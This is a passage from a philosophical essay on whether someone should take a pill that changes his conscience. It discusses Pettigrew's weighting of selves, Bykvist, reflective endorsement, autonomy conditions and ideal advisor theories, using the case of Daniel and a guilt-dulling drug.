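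Sometimes later values don't settle the choice. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, so she will regret her choice either way. Daniel has the reverse problem, because he will approve of whichever choice he makes.

### Agreement between selves, and Bykvist's alternative

Requiring both the present and the future self to approve a choice lets the present self veto any change it doesn't already want. Pettigrew credits David Gauthier with a rule of this sort for plans, on which you should adopt the plan you will consider best at all the times it covers. Such a plan may seem safer because it overrules no earlier or later self, but sometimes none exists. Cheragh, for example, will regret whatever she does. Daniel does have such a plan, which is to refuse the pill. He thinks refusing is best today and, having refused, would still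 think so next month. Taking the pill fails the test because he rejects it today. The callous man can veto the pill that strengthens guilt in the same way.

Even when both selves agree, they may not pick the better life. Bykvist (2007) shows this in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* with a case adapted here as a choice between village and city. Suppose a woman would be much more contented if she lived in the city.

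| Where she lives | How she would feel about her life in the village | How she would feel about her life in the city |
|---|---|---|
| In the village | 0 | −2 |
| In the city | 8 | 6 |

She would rank village life above city life wherever she lived, so if both selves' rankings decided the matter, she should choose the village. But she would feel little about her life there, whereas in the city she would be glad of her life.

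Bykvist therefore compares how she would feel about each life while leading it. Here the comparison is between 0 and 6, so the city is better for her. He argues that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant, because it has no bearing on how that life goes for her. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, he applies the same idea to what it is prudent to do. Under the same rule, Cheragh should compare how she would feel about her life as a novelist with high standards to how she would feel about her life as someone who never wrote the book.

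By this rule Daniel should take the pill, since he would value his life at 9 with it and at 8 without it. But Bykvist limits the rule. He is concerned with what is good for the person, assumes that the lives are equally worthwhile in other respects, and counts only attitudes that are suitably rational and autonomous. He also leaves aside changes of attitude in the middle of a life. Without these limits, the best pill for Daniel would be whichever one made him most pleased with himself. Someone who wanted to resist the conclusion that Daniel should take the pill could appeal to any of them.

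### Weighing all one's selves together

Pettigrew gives every self a say. He treats a person as something like a group whose members take turns making decisions, and he thinks each member should decide on behalf of the whole group. The value of an option is then

U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x), summed over the person's selves,

where uᵢ(x) is how much self i values option x, wᵢ is the weight given to that self, and the weights add up to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the person multiplies these values by probabilities in the usual way.

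In the illustration, if we leave out Daniel's past selves and give his present self weight w, his later self gets 1 − w. Taking the pill then scores 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w, and refusing scores 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8. Taking the pill scores higher only if w is below 1/7, so Daniel should take it only if his later self counts more than six times as much as his present one.

The apparent clear win for refusing depends on the assumption that a 9 from the later Daniel means slightly more than an 8 from the present one. Each Daniel can rank his options and say how much risk he would take to get one rather than another. His answers determine the relative sizes of the gaps on his own scale, but not whether one unit on it equals one unit on the other Daniel's scale. The next table shows how much the result depends on the conversion between the two scales.

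| Later Daniel's approval, on present Daniel's scale | Score for taking the pill | When the pill wins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 − 5w | Never |
| 9 | 9 − 7w | w below 1/7 |
| 12 | 12 − 10w | w below 2/5 |
| 16 | 16 − 14w | w below 4/7 |

In the last row, taking the pill comes out better even if the two selves count equally. Daniel's situation is the same in every row, and only the way we translate his later self's satisfaction differs.

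Pettigrew tries to solve this problem by matching up the scales of different selves. Daniel might look for something the pill wouldn't affect, such as how much worse he finds toothache than a good dinner, and assume that this gap stays the same size. That would work if the pill altered only guilt. If it dulled his feelings generally, he would mind toothache less too, and the gap would shrink, so he couldn't use it as a fixed measure of how much his guilt had changed.

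The weights are just as hard to set. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short post on Open for Debate, Pettigrew says we owe our future selves some weight because our decisions affect them, and our past selves some if they made sacrifices for us. He admits that this allows many different weightings. In his book he also argues for giving more weight to selves that share more memories and values with the present one. This counts against the guilt drug, because the drug would make Daniel's later values less like his present ones. But this weighting also gives his present values extra influence, since they are included in the sum and also help set the weights.

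Strohmaier and Messerli object that choosing the weights brings in moral ideas, such as not selling out one's values, that decision theory was supposed to do without. Their objection is fair, though it's hard to see how the numbers alone could settle the question. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that a single model can describe two situations in which different strategies are reasonable. Daniel's 2, 8 and 9 could describe a man whose pointless scruples make him dread the pill or a decent man who is about to become careless, and we would want to advise these two men differently.

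Some of the selves in the sum also exist only if Daniel makes a particular choice. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Anne is choosing between travelling and settling down with a child. At first travelling scores 1.6 and settling down scores 1.4. They then split the weight of her future self between that self and another possible Anne who would love being settled, and the score for settling down rises to 1.85. It is odd for Anne to give up travelling partly for the sake of a self who can exist only if she gives it up.

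### Arneson's pill

This oddity raises the question of whether a person benefits from satisfying a preference that was created in order to be satisfied. Richard Arneson imagines that he is happily married to Sam, attached to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will painlessly remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easy to satisfy, and over his whole life his desires would be better satisfied with the pill than without it.

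An online essay, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, uses a variant of this case to argue that taking the pill could be worse for Arneson if he doesn't want to take it. If he refuses, he never forms the desires for sermons and television, so no one is left unsatisfied. If he takes it, he gives up attachments he already has. The essay compares this to a dispute about creating people. Many philosophers think we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people for their own sake. Similarly, one can hold that it is good to satisfy the preferences people have but not good to create new ones just to satisfy them. On this view, the later Daniel's 9 would give him no reason to take the pill.

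Some would reply that the two sets of desires are too different to compare. They would then have to say that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be "neither glad nor sad" (Arneson's words) for the friend's sake. Surely most people would be sad for him, and for Sam as well.

Yet ignoring new preferences seems too strict. A boy who hates books may become a man who loves them, and that love is surely part of what makes his life go well, even though he wouldn't have missed it if nobody had taught him to read properly. The essay considers a compromise in which new satisfactions count but must exceed the losses by some margin, but rejects it as still imposing too much on people. The compromise fits the cases of the boy and the pill better than either extreme does, but someone would have to decide how large the margin should be.

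In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve explains why no rule of this kind is likely to satisfy us. He distinguishes people's limited preferences, which are what they want given their present tastes and values, from their extended preferences, which also cover which tastes and values to have. For example, a struggling artist may want to be a successful artist, and may also want to avoid becoming someone who would rather be a banker.

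Voorhoeve measures the artist's extended preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. The best outcome, being a successful artist who loves art, gets 1, and the worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's values, gets 0. If he values his present life at 0.8, he is indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. He values being a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3. But if he became that banker, without anyone coercing him or damaging his reasoning, he might value that life at 1.

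If we judge the artist's welfare by the values he has at each moment, becoming a banker raises it from 0.8 to 1. A push towards banking would then benefit him more than money that helped him stay an artist, although he now wants to stay one. If we judge by his present values instead, his welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and we would have to tell a contented banker that he is badly off by standards he no longer accepts. Averaging his values over time has both faults. Suppose he spends thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker, and we weight his values by how long he held them. Evening classes to revive his love of art would count as making him better off, even though by then he sees no point in them.

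Voorhoeve takes this as a reason to look for a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on satisfying preferences. He suggests that one promising candidate is a list of things that people with different values can recognise as good, such as health, leisure and developing one's abilities. The list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. It wouldn't settle Daniel's case, but it would give him something to consider besides how satisfied he expects to be.

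### Why conscience is harder than taste

Many changes of taste cause no trouble for any of these rules. Voorhoeve describes a woman who cares only about pleasure and plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant. By her birthday, she prefers steak. She should go to the steak house, because she always wanted whichever dinner she would enjoy more.

Bykvist points out that his desire to be honest and healthy in the future, by contrast, doesn't depend on his still having that desire then. He wants to be honest even if he becomes someone who would be happy to lie. If Daniel values keeping promises in this way, it is no comfort to him today that he won't mind breaking them next month, because his not minding is part of what worries him.

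The other difference is that much of the harm will fall on people other than Daniel. He is the one who misses out if he loses his taste for concerts, but if he loses his guilt about broken promises, his brother waits for help that doesn't come. Likewise, the peasants would lose their land if the Russian had a change of heart. None of the rules so far counts these people's interests directly. Bykvist's rule concerns what is good for the person choosing, and Pettigrew's sum covers only the selves of one person. If Daniel cares about his brother, his brother's interests will affect the numbers he assigns, but the guilt drug may weaken that concern. The later Daniel's 9 could be so high partly because he has stopped feeling bad about what he does to his brother.

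In the illustration, the pill does best when all the weight goes to Daniel's later self, and even then it beats refusing by only 1. If we could measure his brother's loss on the same scale and subtract it, any loss greater than 1 would make refusing the better choice, whatever weights Daniel gave his own selves. With the pill that strengthens guilt, counting the effects on other people can instead favor taking it. A careless man who takes it may sleep worse and enjoy himself less, while everyone who relies on him is better off.

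The essay on replaceable desires sets such effects aside because it concerns only what is best for Arneson. One way it does so is to suppose that his family and friends get similar pills and no longer care about losing him. Daniel's brother could take such a pill too. He would stop minding that Daniel lets him down, and both brothers would be perfectly satisfied, but he would still have hurt his back carrying the wardrobe alone.

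## Reflective endorsement and its circularity

The rules for weighing Daniel's present and later selves all depend on how strongly each self wants something, not on whether he approves of wanting it. People often disapprove of their own motives. A smoker craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't. A mother resents her daughter's success and is ashamed of resenting it. Many philosophers think a motive has authority only if its owner approves of it on reflection. On this view, the smoker should follow his wish to be rid of the craving, because that is the desire he approves of when he reflects.

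Reflective endorsement seems to give Daniel a way to judge the guilt drug, but once he has taken it, his approval depends on feelings the drug has altered.

### Hume's test

David Hume thought that we judge people's characters by feeling. We imagine how a person's character affects those around him, share some of their pleasure or pain, and approve or disapprove accordingly. At the end of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he says this moral sense gains force when we use it to judge the principles it comes from and approve of them. It comes from sympathy, which makes people kinder and more pleasant to live with, so we approve of sympathy through the moral sense that sympathy produces.

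Not everything would pass such a test. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard contrasts Hume's moral sense with reason, which on his account undermines its own conclusions when it relies only on itself. The moral sense could have failed too, so its success seems to count somewhat in its favor.

If Daniel surveyed his motives before taking the pill, he would probably get a mixed result. His guilt makes him turn up when he has promised to, and his brother is better off for it. But the month of sleep he has lost to it hasn't helped anyone. He might reasonably approve of feeling guilty and disapprove of feeling this guilty. After taking the pill, he surveys his motives again and feels no disapproval, either because there is nothing to disapprove of or because he has lost the ability to disapprove.

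Hume would tell Daniel to look at himself through his brother's eyes, since Hume thinks we should judge a character from the standpoint of the people who live with it. If the pill has dulled only guilt, Daniel can still share his brother's disappointment and dislike what caused it. If he loses his sympathy too, the test no longer works, and Hume has little to say to him. *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) describes a "sensible knave" who is honest except when he can safely cheat. Hume admits that if the man's heart doesn't rebel against this, an argument that satisfies him will be hard to find.

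### Frankfurt's addicts and Korsgaard's identities

Harry Frankfurt looked for authority in second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or lack some other desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition if the person wants that other desire to be the one he acts on. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an unwilling addict, who doesn't want his craving to determine what he does and feels defeated when it does, and a willing addict, who is pleased with his craving and wouldn't give it up.

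If Daniel, lying awake, hated his guilt and didn't want it to influence him the next time he had a concert ticket, he was in the unwilling addict's position, and the pill freed him. But if he hated the guilt and still wanted it to stop him next time, the pill took away a motive he endorsed. Frankfurt's account can distinguish these cases before Daniel takes the pill but not afterwards, because either way he then feels little guilt, doesn't want to feel more and acts without inner conflict.

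Frankfurt's later work makes this problem harder to fix. He came to describe the ideal as wholeheartedness, which means being satisfied with one's desires and having no restless wish to change them. He also held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with a desire. By this standard, a man on the guilt drug is closer to the ideal than most people are.

For Korsgaard, reasons come from practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a doctor or someone's brother. In her view, if a person would lose his sense of who he is by failing to do something, he is obliged to do it. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, groups Korsgaard's view with Frankfurt's, because in both a person steps back from part of himself and approves or disapproves of it. Before taking the pill, Daniel can't skip the move and still think of himself as a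 good brother, but afterward he may skip it and still think so, or stop caring whether he is one.

Korsgaard argues that Daniel can stop valuing himself as a brother but can't as easily stop valuing himself as a human being. He can't act without reasons, and she thinks this commits him to valuing his own humanity and therefore everyone else's. If she is right, he still owes his brother something, whatever drug he has taken. G. A. Cohen replied in the same book that a Mafioso can endorse his code of strength and honour just as firmly. Korsgaard answers that the Mafioso would give up the code if he reflected far enough. She may be right, but Daniel also has to do the reflecting himself, and guilt was one of the things that used to prompt him to start.

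### When the approval changes too

Someone torn between his present and future preferences could ask which of them he would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. Before adopting a child, a man prefers to be someone who puts his friends and volunteer work first. If he adopts, he will prefer to be someone who puts his child first. His present and future higher-order preferences therefore conflict too, so they don't settle which preferences he should act on.

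Callard explains why this is hard to escape. Her example is a person with exactly three values. If this person asks whether the first is valuable, she puts her "finger on the scales", because she answers as someone who already holds it. She can try to set it aside by asking whether a person with only the other two values ought to adopt the first. But if the answer is no, she still can't infer what she should do, because she isn't that person. Daniel can likewise work out what someone who had never felt guilt would think of guilt, or what his old self thought of it, but he can't learn from either answer which of them to trust.

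It is also unclear when a person has to approve of a motive. As Pettigrew points out, if approval only has to accompany the motive, a contented addict counts as governing himself, which many people would deny. If approval has to come beforehand, many new parents don't count as governing themselves, because they didn't endorse their new priorities until they had a baby to look after.

An older objection concerns why higher-order desires should have any authority. Gary Watson argued in 1975 that they are simply more desires, so adding them to a conflict does not settle which desire should prevail. Pettigrew cites Marilyn Friedman, who wrote about the same problem in 1986. When a person's desires clash with her view of which desires to have, why should she always change the desires and never the view?

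Huckleberry Finn shows that higher-order desires can be the mistaken ones. He has grown up believing that helping someone escape from slavery is stealing, so he is ashamed of wanting to help Jim. He helps him anyway and concludes that he must be wicked. By Frankfurt's test, Huck's sympathy is like the unwilling addict's craving, a desire that overpowers him, yet most readers think his sympathy is the best thing about him.

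### How much approval proves

Someone could drop the claim that approval gives a motive its authority and say only that it is a sign of a good one. A sign can be useful without being perfect, as a cough is a sign of illness. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much Daniel's approval is worth. If p is the chance that the change was good before anyone asks him, g is how often people approve of good changes, and b is how often they approve of bad ones, then

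P(good, given that he approves) = gp / (gp + b(1 − p)).

The numbers in this table are invented, and in every row the chance starts at 0.5.

| Approve after a good change | Approve after a bad change | Chance it was good if he approves | Chance it was good if he disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the first row, people approve of good and bad changes equally often, so even sincere approval is no evidence that a change was good. In the second row, if half of 200 people have changed for the better, 150 of the 200 approve of their change, and 90 of those 150 (60%) have changed for the better. Of the 50 who disapprove, only 10 (20%) have. Regret is therefore much better evidence than approval in this case, because people regret changes less readily than they approve of them.

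Asking Daniel again won't help much, because the same altered feelings would produce each answer. If he approved on ten separate days, the last nine approvals would add almost nothing. Treating all ten as independent would, on the second row's figures, wrongly raise the chance from 0.5 to about 0.98. His refusal beforehand can be just as uninformative, if his scruples would make him reject good and bad pills alike.

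Real psychiatric patients have given this kind of approval. In *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes shy, hesitant people who became confident and decisive on the drug and asked to stay on it after their original symptoms had gone. Erler (2013), in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, points out that some of them may have been depressed for most of their lives, so the drug may have made them well for the first time rather than better than well. If so, we have good reason to think the change helped them. But that reason comes from what we know about depression, and we would have it even without asking them whether they were pleased.

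To use the formula, we also need g and b, which we can find only by sorting changes into good and bad without relying on people's approval of them. We need some other standard, such as the advice of an imagined, better-informed Daniel, to judge how much weight approval deserves, so approval can't be the whole test.

### How the change came about

If the process that produced Daniel's present approval makes it suspect, an obvious remedy is to examine that process. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its formation, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. The person must also be minimally rational, not deceiving themselves, and free from anything that hampers their reflection.

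Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) tests such ideas with a thought experiment about two philosophers. Ann chose to devote herself to her work. Beth is less dedicated, so their dean secretly has her brainwashed into having Ann's values. They are now equally devoted and satisfied, but only Ann's devotion seems to be her own. Mele concludes that a person isn't autonomous in holding a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her ability to control her own mind, she can't get rid of it, she didn't arrange the bypassing, and nothing she already cared about on her own account supports it.

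Robert Noggle, whom Callard discusses, describes a stricter view that he thinks is common among philosophers. On this view, a self develops by its own internal logic, so a new attitude is authentic if it grows intelligibly out of the person's existing core attitudes. Attitudes produced by "nefarious brain surgery" or a sudden brain injury fail this test. The next table applies the conditions to three cases.

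| Condition | Someone slips Daniel the pill | Daniel chooses the pill | Parents teach a small child to keep promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman | Fails, if he would have resisted at the start | Passes, if he was thinking clearly | Hard to apply |
| Mele | Fails, if the effect is permanent | Passes | Passes |
| Noggle's picture | Fails | Fails | Fails for the child's first values |

They all handle the spiked drink well, but the other cases in the table are harder. Mele's condition allows the chosen pill because Daniel arranged the bypassing himself, and it allows the parents' influence because a small child has little control over her own mind to bypass. Noggle's account rules out the chosen pill because the loss of guilt comes from chemistry, even if Daniel's decision to take it grows out of his concerns. It also rules out a child's first values, which have no earlier attitudes to grow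 out of.

Christman's condition is hard to apply to small children because they resist many good lessons and can't yet reflect on how they are being taught. We could ask the child once she has grown up, but she would answer with the values her parents gave her. A pill that takes several weeks to work raises a similar difficulty. Daniel might resist in the first week and not in the third, so the result depends on when we ask. Requiring that nothing hamper his reflection doesn't clearly help either. The guilt drug leaves his reasoning intact, so whether it hampers him depends on whether guilt is part of reflecting well, which is what we wanted to know.

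A defender of these conditions could make an exception for children and say that good parents build up a child's ability to question what they teach. That seems right, but then the objection to a change is that it leaves a person less able to judge it. This objection applies to the guilt drug even if Daniel freely chose it.

### Growing into a value

Callard thinks it is a mistake to look for authority in the earlier self. She starts with a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she hasn't really changed. If it doesn't, the value reached her by accident or from outside, and the change isn't her own work. If she decided to acquire the value, we have to ask which values led her to that decision, and the dilemma starts again.

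Callard answers that people can grasp a value partly. A woman who is bored by classical music may have an inkling that she is missing something. She goes to concerts and pinches herself to stay awake, which a music lover wouldn't need to do. Callard calls this aspiration. The woman hopes that the listener she is trying to become will approve of her, rather than approving of that listener in advance, and she treats her present judgement as the one that needs correcting.

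A callous man who notices that his sister never asks him for help may half suspect that he is missing something. On Callard's account, he then has a reason to work at caring about promises. His present values alone could not give him this reason, and he can't yet see its full force. He might begin by copying a friend who keeps her word, until he no longer needs to copy her.

Unlike aspiring, taking the guilt drug doesn't require Daniel to practise, learn from anyone, or understand a little more each week. Callard contrasts the aspirant with a patient, who can leave the medical knowledge to the doctor because she already knows she wants a cure. A music student has to learn to appreciate music herself. Someone with crushing scruples could aspire to a calmer conscience, perhaps with a therapist's help, and a mild drug might make that easier, much as coffee helps at a concert. But he would still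 have to practise and learn.

Callard accepts that other people managed our ethical development in early childhood, so aspiration explains how we build on our first values rather than how we got them. The harder problem is that people can work their way into bad values. A boy who admires the older members of a gang may have an inkling of what they call respect. He forces himself not to look away from a beating, and eventually he sees in it what they see. Callard describes aspiration as learning, and nobody can learn a value that isn't there, so she could say that the boy only seems to be aspiring. But he couldn't tell the difference, and his later self will be proud of him.

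### Choosing from who one is now

McQueen gives more authority to the present self. In *Choosing to be changed*, he imagines Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering aid work in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. But she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and that gives her a reason to go. Similarly, someone might miss a football match to comfort a bereaved friend because that is what a good friend does, without first comparing how the two evenings would feel.

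McQueen argues that Julia can rely on her identity even though Syria could change it, because she needn't worry about values she can neither predict nor control. Julia acts with integrity if she does what her current values require. Some people care about something so much that they can't bring themselves to act against it. Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther, who said he could do no other.

This differs from going by present preferences, because only values that Julia endorses count. McQueen also thinks that the reasons for such a choice should often be acceptable to the people it directly affects. For example, "to find out what it was like" is a poor answer to a child who asks why her parents had her.

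By this test, Daniel should refuse the pill if he values being a brother people can rely on, even though Mele's condition would let him take it. If he is too ashamed to phone, the same value might favour a small dose. He could check his reason by imagining telling it to his brother. "I took it so that I could face you" might be acceptable, but "I took it so that I wouldn't mind letting you down" would not be.

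This is the most useful advice so far for someone in Daniel's position, but it works because he already values the right thing. A callous man who prides himself on being carefree can refuse the guilt-strengthening pill with integrity. The demand for reasons others could accept may stop him, since his sister might not accept his, but then he is constrained by her claims on him rather than by his identity. The approach doesn't work for assessing upbringing either. A small child has no endorsed identity to choose from, and an adult's identity comes partly from how his parents raised him.

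### Owens's pharmacy

Julia can choose as she does because she takes some of her values as given. David Owens imagines losing that advantage in "Disenchantment" (in Antony's *Philosophers without Gods*, 2007). A man who suspects his partner of infidelity goes to the Pharmacy of the Future for Credon, a pill that makes people trust their partners. The pharmacist asks whether he has considered Libermine, which would stop him minding about affairs, or Solox, which would make him happy without a partner.

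The man says that Solox might make travel easier, but he has no wish to travel. The pharmacist has a pill that would make him want to. The man protests that he wouldn't be himself on Libermine. The pharmacist points out that the man was willing to replace his suspicious nature with a trusting one.

He could just buy Credon, which costs no more than a chocolate bar, knowing that he will be content once it works. But he would be equally content on Libermine. Owens concludes that the buyer needs a reason that strikes him as good before he chooses, and that he can have one only if he treats some of his desires as fixed. Someone who drinks coffee to stay awake at work takes his desire to work for granted. If he could get rid of that desire as easily as he gets rid of sleepiness, he could no longer use it to decide whether to drink the coffee or go to bed.

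John Danaher thinks Owens exaggerates. In *Is human enhancement disenchanting?* (2013), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he argues that a customer who wants to save his relationship will ignore the pills that wouldn't save it. Nobody becomes confused on hearing of a drug that causes a craving for chocolate milk. Even if every part of our character became adjustable, our moral standards could stay fixed and guide us. Danaher concedes that enhancement might alter those standards too, and the guilt drug may well do that.

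His first reply still helps. If Daniel went to the pharmacy because he couldn't face his brother, he has a reason to prefer a pill that would help him apologise to one that would stop him caring. But he can use that reason only while he still wants to make up with his brother.

Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *The Pharmacy of the Future and You*, replies that the supposed fixed points were always open to change. Western societies once forbade divorce but came to accept it as people grew richer and got better contraception. Bailey expects them to learn how to use new drugs by the same trial and error. That may work for many drugs, but people have to notice an error before they can learn from it, and a man on Credon whose partner is unfaithful will go on believing her excuses.

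Owens suspects that the idea of a true self, the person one really is underneath, is a superstition. Erler defends a version of it because he thinks we can't understand some cases if being authentic only means creating oneself. But he rejects the general claim that enhancing mood or personality makes people inauthentic. Some changes do, but others could make people's feelings fit their reasons better, as reducing excessive guilt would. Daniel can't tell from his own approval whether he has reduced his guilt too far, since he may be just as pleased with a dose that is too strong.

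### Why education is not exempt

Many people who would refuse the guilt drug would gladly raise a child to feel guilty about breaking promises. Daniel's parents presumably raised him this way, and he approves of it with the conscience they gave him. A boy who grows up during a family feud may learn to be ashamed of letting an insult pass, and be just as grateful to the father who taught him. Ordinary upbringing therefore passes the test of later approval in the same way both pills do.

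Education works partly by giving reasons, which a pill doesn't do. A teacher who explains how a lie hurts people gives the child a reason the child can check. But before they can weigh an argument, children learn a great deal from praise, scolding and imitation, including what counts as a good reason.

Good education has one advantage, because it can make approval less automatic. If children learn to argue with their teachers and meet people who live differently, some of them will reject part of what they have learned, as the woman who left her strict church did. Such an education lowers the rate at which people approve of bad changes. If it brought that rate down from 0.6 to 0.3 and left the rate for good changes at 0.9, then by Bayes' rule a person's approval would raise the chance that a change was good from 0.5 to 0.75, instead of to 0.6. Parents who punish every doubt bring the two rates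 closer together again, even without drugs.

A drug could in principle also help, for example by calming a man enough to think about something he had been too frightened to face. A drug that weakens guilt probably hinders such reflection, because guilt is one of the feelings that lead people to find fault with themselves. Strengthening guilt doesn't solve the problem either. A man who has taken too much of a guilt-strengthening drug may lie awake over a birthday card that arrived a day late, and feel too guilty about his old self to consider going back.

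## What would make a changed conscience better or worse

We could decide how much weight to give Daniel's approval of his pill if we already knew which changes of conscience are good. But what makes such a change good depends on what morality is, and philosophers disagree about that.

The simplest view is that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, calls this naive relativism and objects that nobody could then be mistaken about right and wrong. Daniel would have been right both to condemn himself last month and to shrug it off now. The callous man would have been right to break promises cheerfully, and also right to feel ashamed of it after taking the pill that strengthens guilt. Neither man could have improved, because he would have had no mistake to correct.

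If moral progress is possible, people must be able to hold wrong moral opinions. Philosophers give different explanations of how a moral opinion can be wrong, and these lead to different conclusions about the two pills.

### Moral truths independent of attitudes

Moral realists, in the strong sense used here, think some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels about them. On this view, Daniel's pill did him good if it brought his guilt closer to what the broken promise deserved, and harm if it took his guilt further away, however satisfied he is with the result. If everyone in his town took the pill and stopped minding broken promises, the whole town could be wrong. The callous man improves if his old cheerfulness was a mistake about what he owed people, though too strong a dose could make him feel guiltier than he should.

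A realist can say that moral facts make moral judgments right or wrong, just as the number of beans in a jar makes a guess good or bad. Relativists sometimes ask what such facts are supposed to do, since they can't stop a murder. The realist can answer that moral facts don't need to prevent bad acts, any more than the number of beans needs to prevent bad guesses.

Explaining how we learn these facts is harder. Many realists think we learn moral truths partly through intuition, meaning how acts strike us. If guilt helped Daniel see what he owed his brother, the pill made his moral judgment worse, but if guilt was distorting his judgment, the pill corrected it. Realism implies that there is an answer, but Daniel would have to find it using the judgment that the pill changed.

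### Standards built from one's own standpoint

Constructivists think that moral standards come from the standpoint of people who have to decide what to do. In Sharon Street's version, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own values and the facts. People can still make mistakes, because they often don't see what follows from their values. For example, Daniel may value his brother's trust but not realise he will lose it unless he phones.

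Just after taking the pill, Daniel still loves his brother and believes that promises bind him. These values imply that he should turn up next time, but he is now less likely to do it, so the pill has made him worse by his own standard. But if the rest of his values slowly adjust until nothing he cares about counts against going to the concert, he makes no mistake by going.

Street grants that an imaginary Caligula would have reason to torture people for fun if he valued doing so and had no conflicting values. Korsgaard would disagree, because on her view even Caligula is committed to valuing his victims' humanity.

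On Street's view, whether the pill that strengthens guilt makes the callous man's conscience better also depends on what he already values. If he values his sister's company and his broken promises are driving her away, the pill helps him live by what he already cares about. If nothing he values conflicts with his callousness, the pill replaces one consistent outlook with another, and Street's view provides no standard outside the two outlooks for ranking them.

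### The advice of a better-informed self

Another group of philosophers asks what Daniel would want if he knew more. Rosati (1995) calls their theories "Ideal Advisor" theories. Henry Sidgwick suggested the idea, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed it. In Railton's version, what is good for Daniel is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors in reasoning. This fully informed Daniel is the advisor, and he can want things for the actual Daniel that he doesn't want for himself. For example, he would want Daniel to carry a map, even though he never gets lost himself.

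David Lewis and Michael Smith extended the approach beyond a person's own good. Lewis holds that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Smith holds that we have reason to do what our fully rational selves would want us to do in our actual situation. He expects all fully rational people to agree about this, whereas Lewis allows that different people might end up valuing different things.

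Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of such theories to two intuitions that they combine. One is that nothing can be good for a person if it has no connection to what could move her. The other is that the motives she would have if fully informed are better than those she has in ignorance.

But we have to decide which Daniel to inform. The guilt drug didn't change his factual beliefs, so more information may not restore his guilt. An advisor developed from the old Daniel might recommend refusing the pill, while one developed from the new Daniel might recommend taking it. If Smith is right, the two advisors would eventually agree. Otherwise, choosing between them is as hard as choosing between the old Daniel and the new one.

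Information is only one way to improve a person's standpoint. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay that defines a general form of the view, lists several others. The table applies some of the essay's procedures to Daniel after the pill.

| How we improve his standpoint | Would he again think he should feel guilty? |
|---|---|
| Give him all the relevant facts | Probably not, since he never lost any |
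| Have him imagine the facts vividly | Perhaps, if he can still feel for his brother |
| Remove his biases | Only if feeling too little guilt counts as a bias |
| Have people with different outlooks negotiate | It depends on who takes part |

The third procedure requires us to know how much guilt is too little, and the fourth requires us to know whose outlook deserves consideration. We hoped the advisor would answer these questions.

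Rosati objects that no single advisor could hold every perspective the theory requires. To compare Daniel's possible lives, the advisor has to know what each is like from the inside. But nobody can find broken promises painful, as someone with a strong conscience does, and at the same time not find them painful, as someone without guilt does. The advisor could try the lives one after the other, but the second would affect how he felt about his memories of the first, so he might give different advice if he tried them in the opposite order.

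A panel of advisors, one for each life, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide how many votes each advisor gets. Pettigrew had the same trouble setting weights for a person's different selves.

Rosati also doubts that the advisor's opinion has any authority over the person advised. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains that Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, sets out a related worry. The theory identifies people with their current motives, so it seems unable to deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. A man may have an ideal of being reliable but hardly any motive to get out of bed and help someone move. Beaulieu replies that we can count his ideals among his motives. That seems right, and it helps Daniel before he takes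 the pill, because the advisor will then share his ideal of being a good brother. It helps less afterwards if the ideal has faded along with the guilt.

### Enoch's watch

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in checking the battery. Similarly, if Daniel's attitudes make things valuable, there seems to be no reason to improve them before consulting them. Wanting to improve them suggests that we think he could miss value that doesn't depend on his attitudes.

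One answer is to judge a changed conscience against a normal one, by analogy with colour. Perhaps being red just means looking red to people, but we mean people with normal eyesight in ordinary daylight, not someone in tinted glasses. We can pick out those conditions because nearly everyone agrees about what normal sight is. People agree much less about how much guilt is normal, and even if they agreed more, it would be odd to conclude that the average conscience must be the best one.

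David Sobel argues that philosophers who base value on desire have their own reason to prefer informed desires. For example, telling someone that the yellow box is empty helps him get the chocolates he wants. In his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch objects that these philosophers usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting all of them.

Sobel's argument seems to work for the yellow box, but not for the guilt drug, because Daniel isn't ignorant of anything. To prefer the old Daniel's attitudes to the new Daniel's, we would have to say that his guilt made him a better judge, and knowing more facts isn't enough to explain how.

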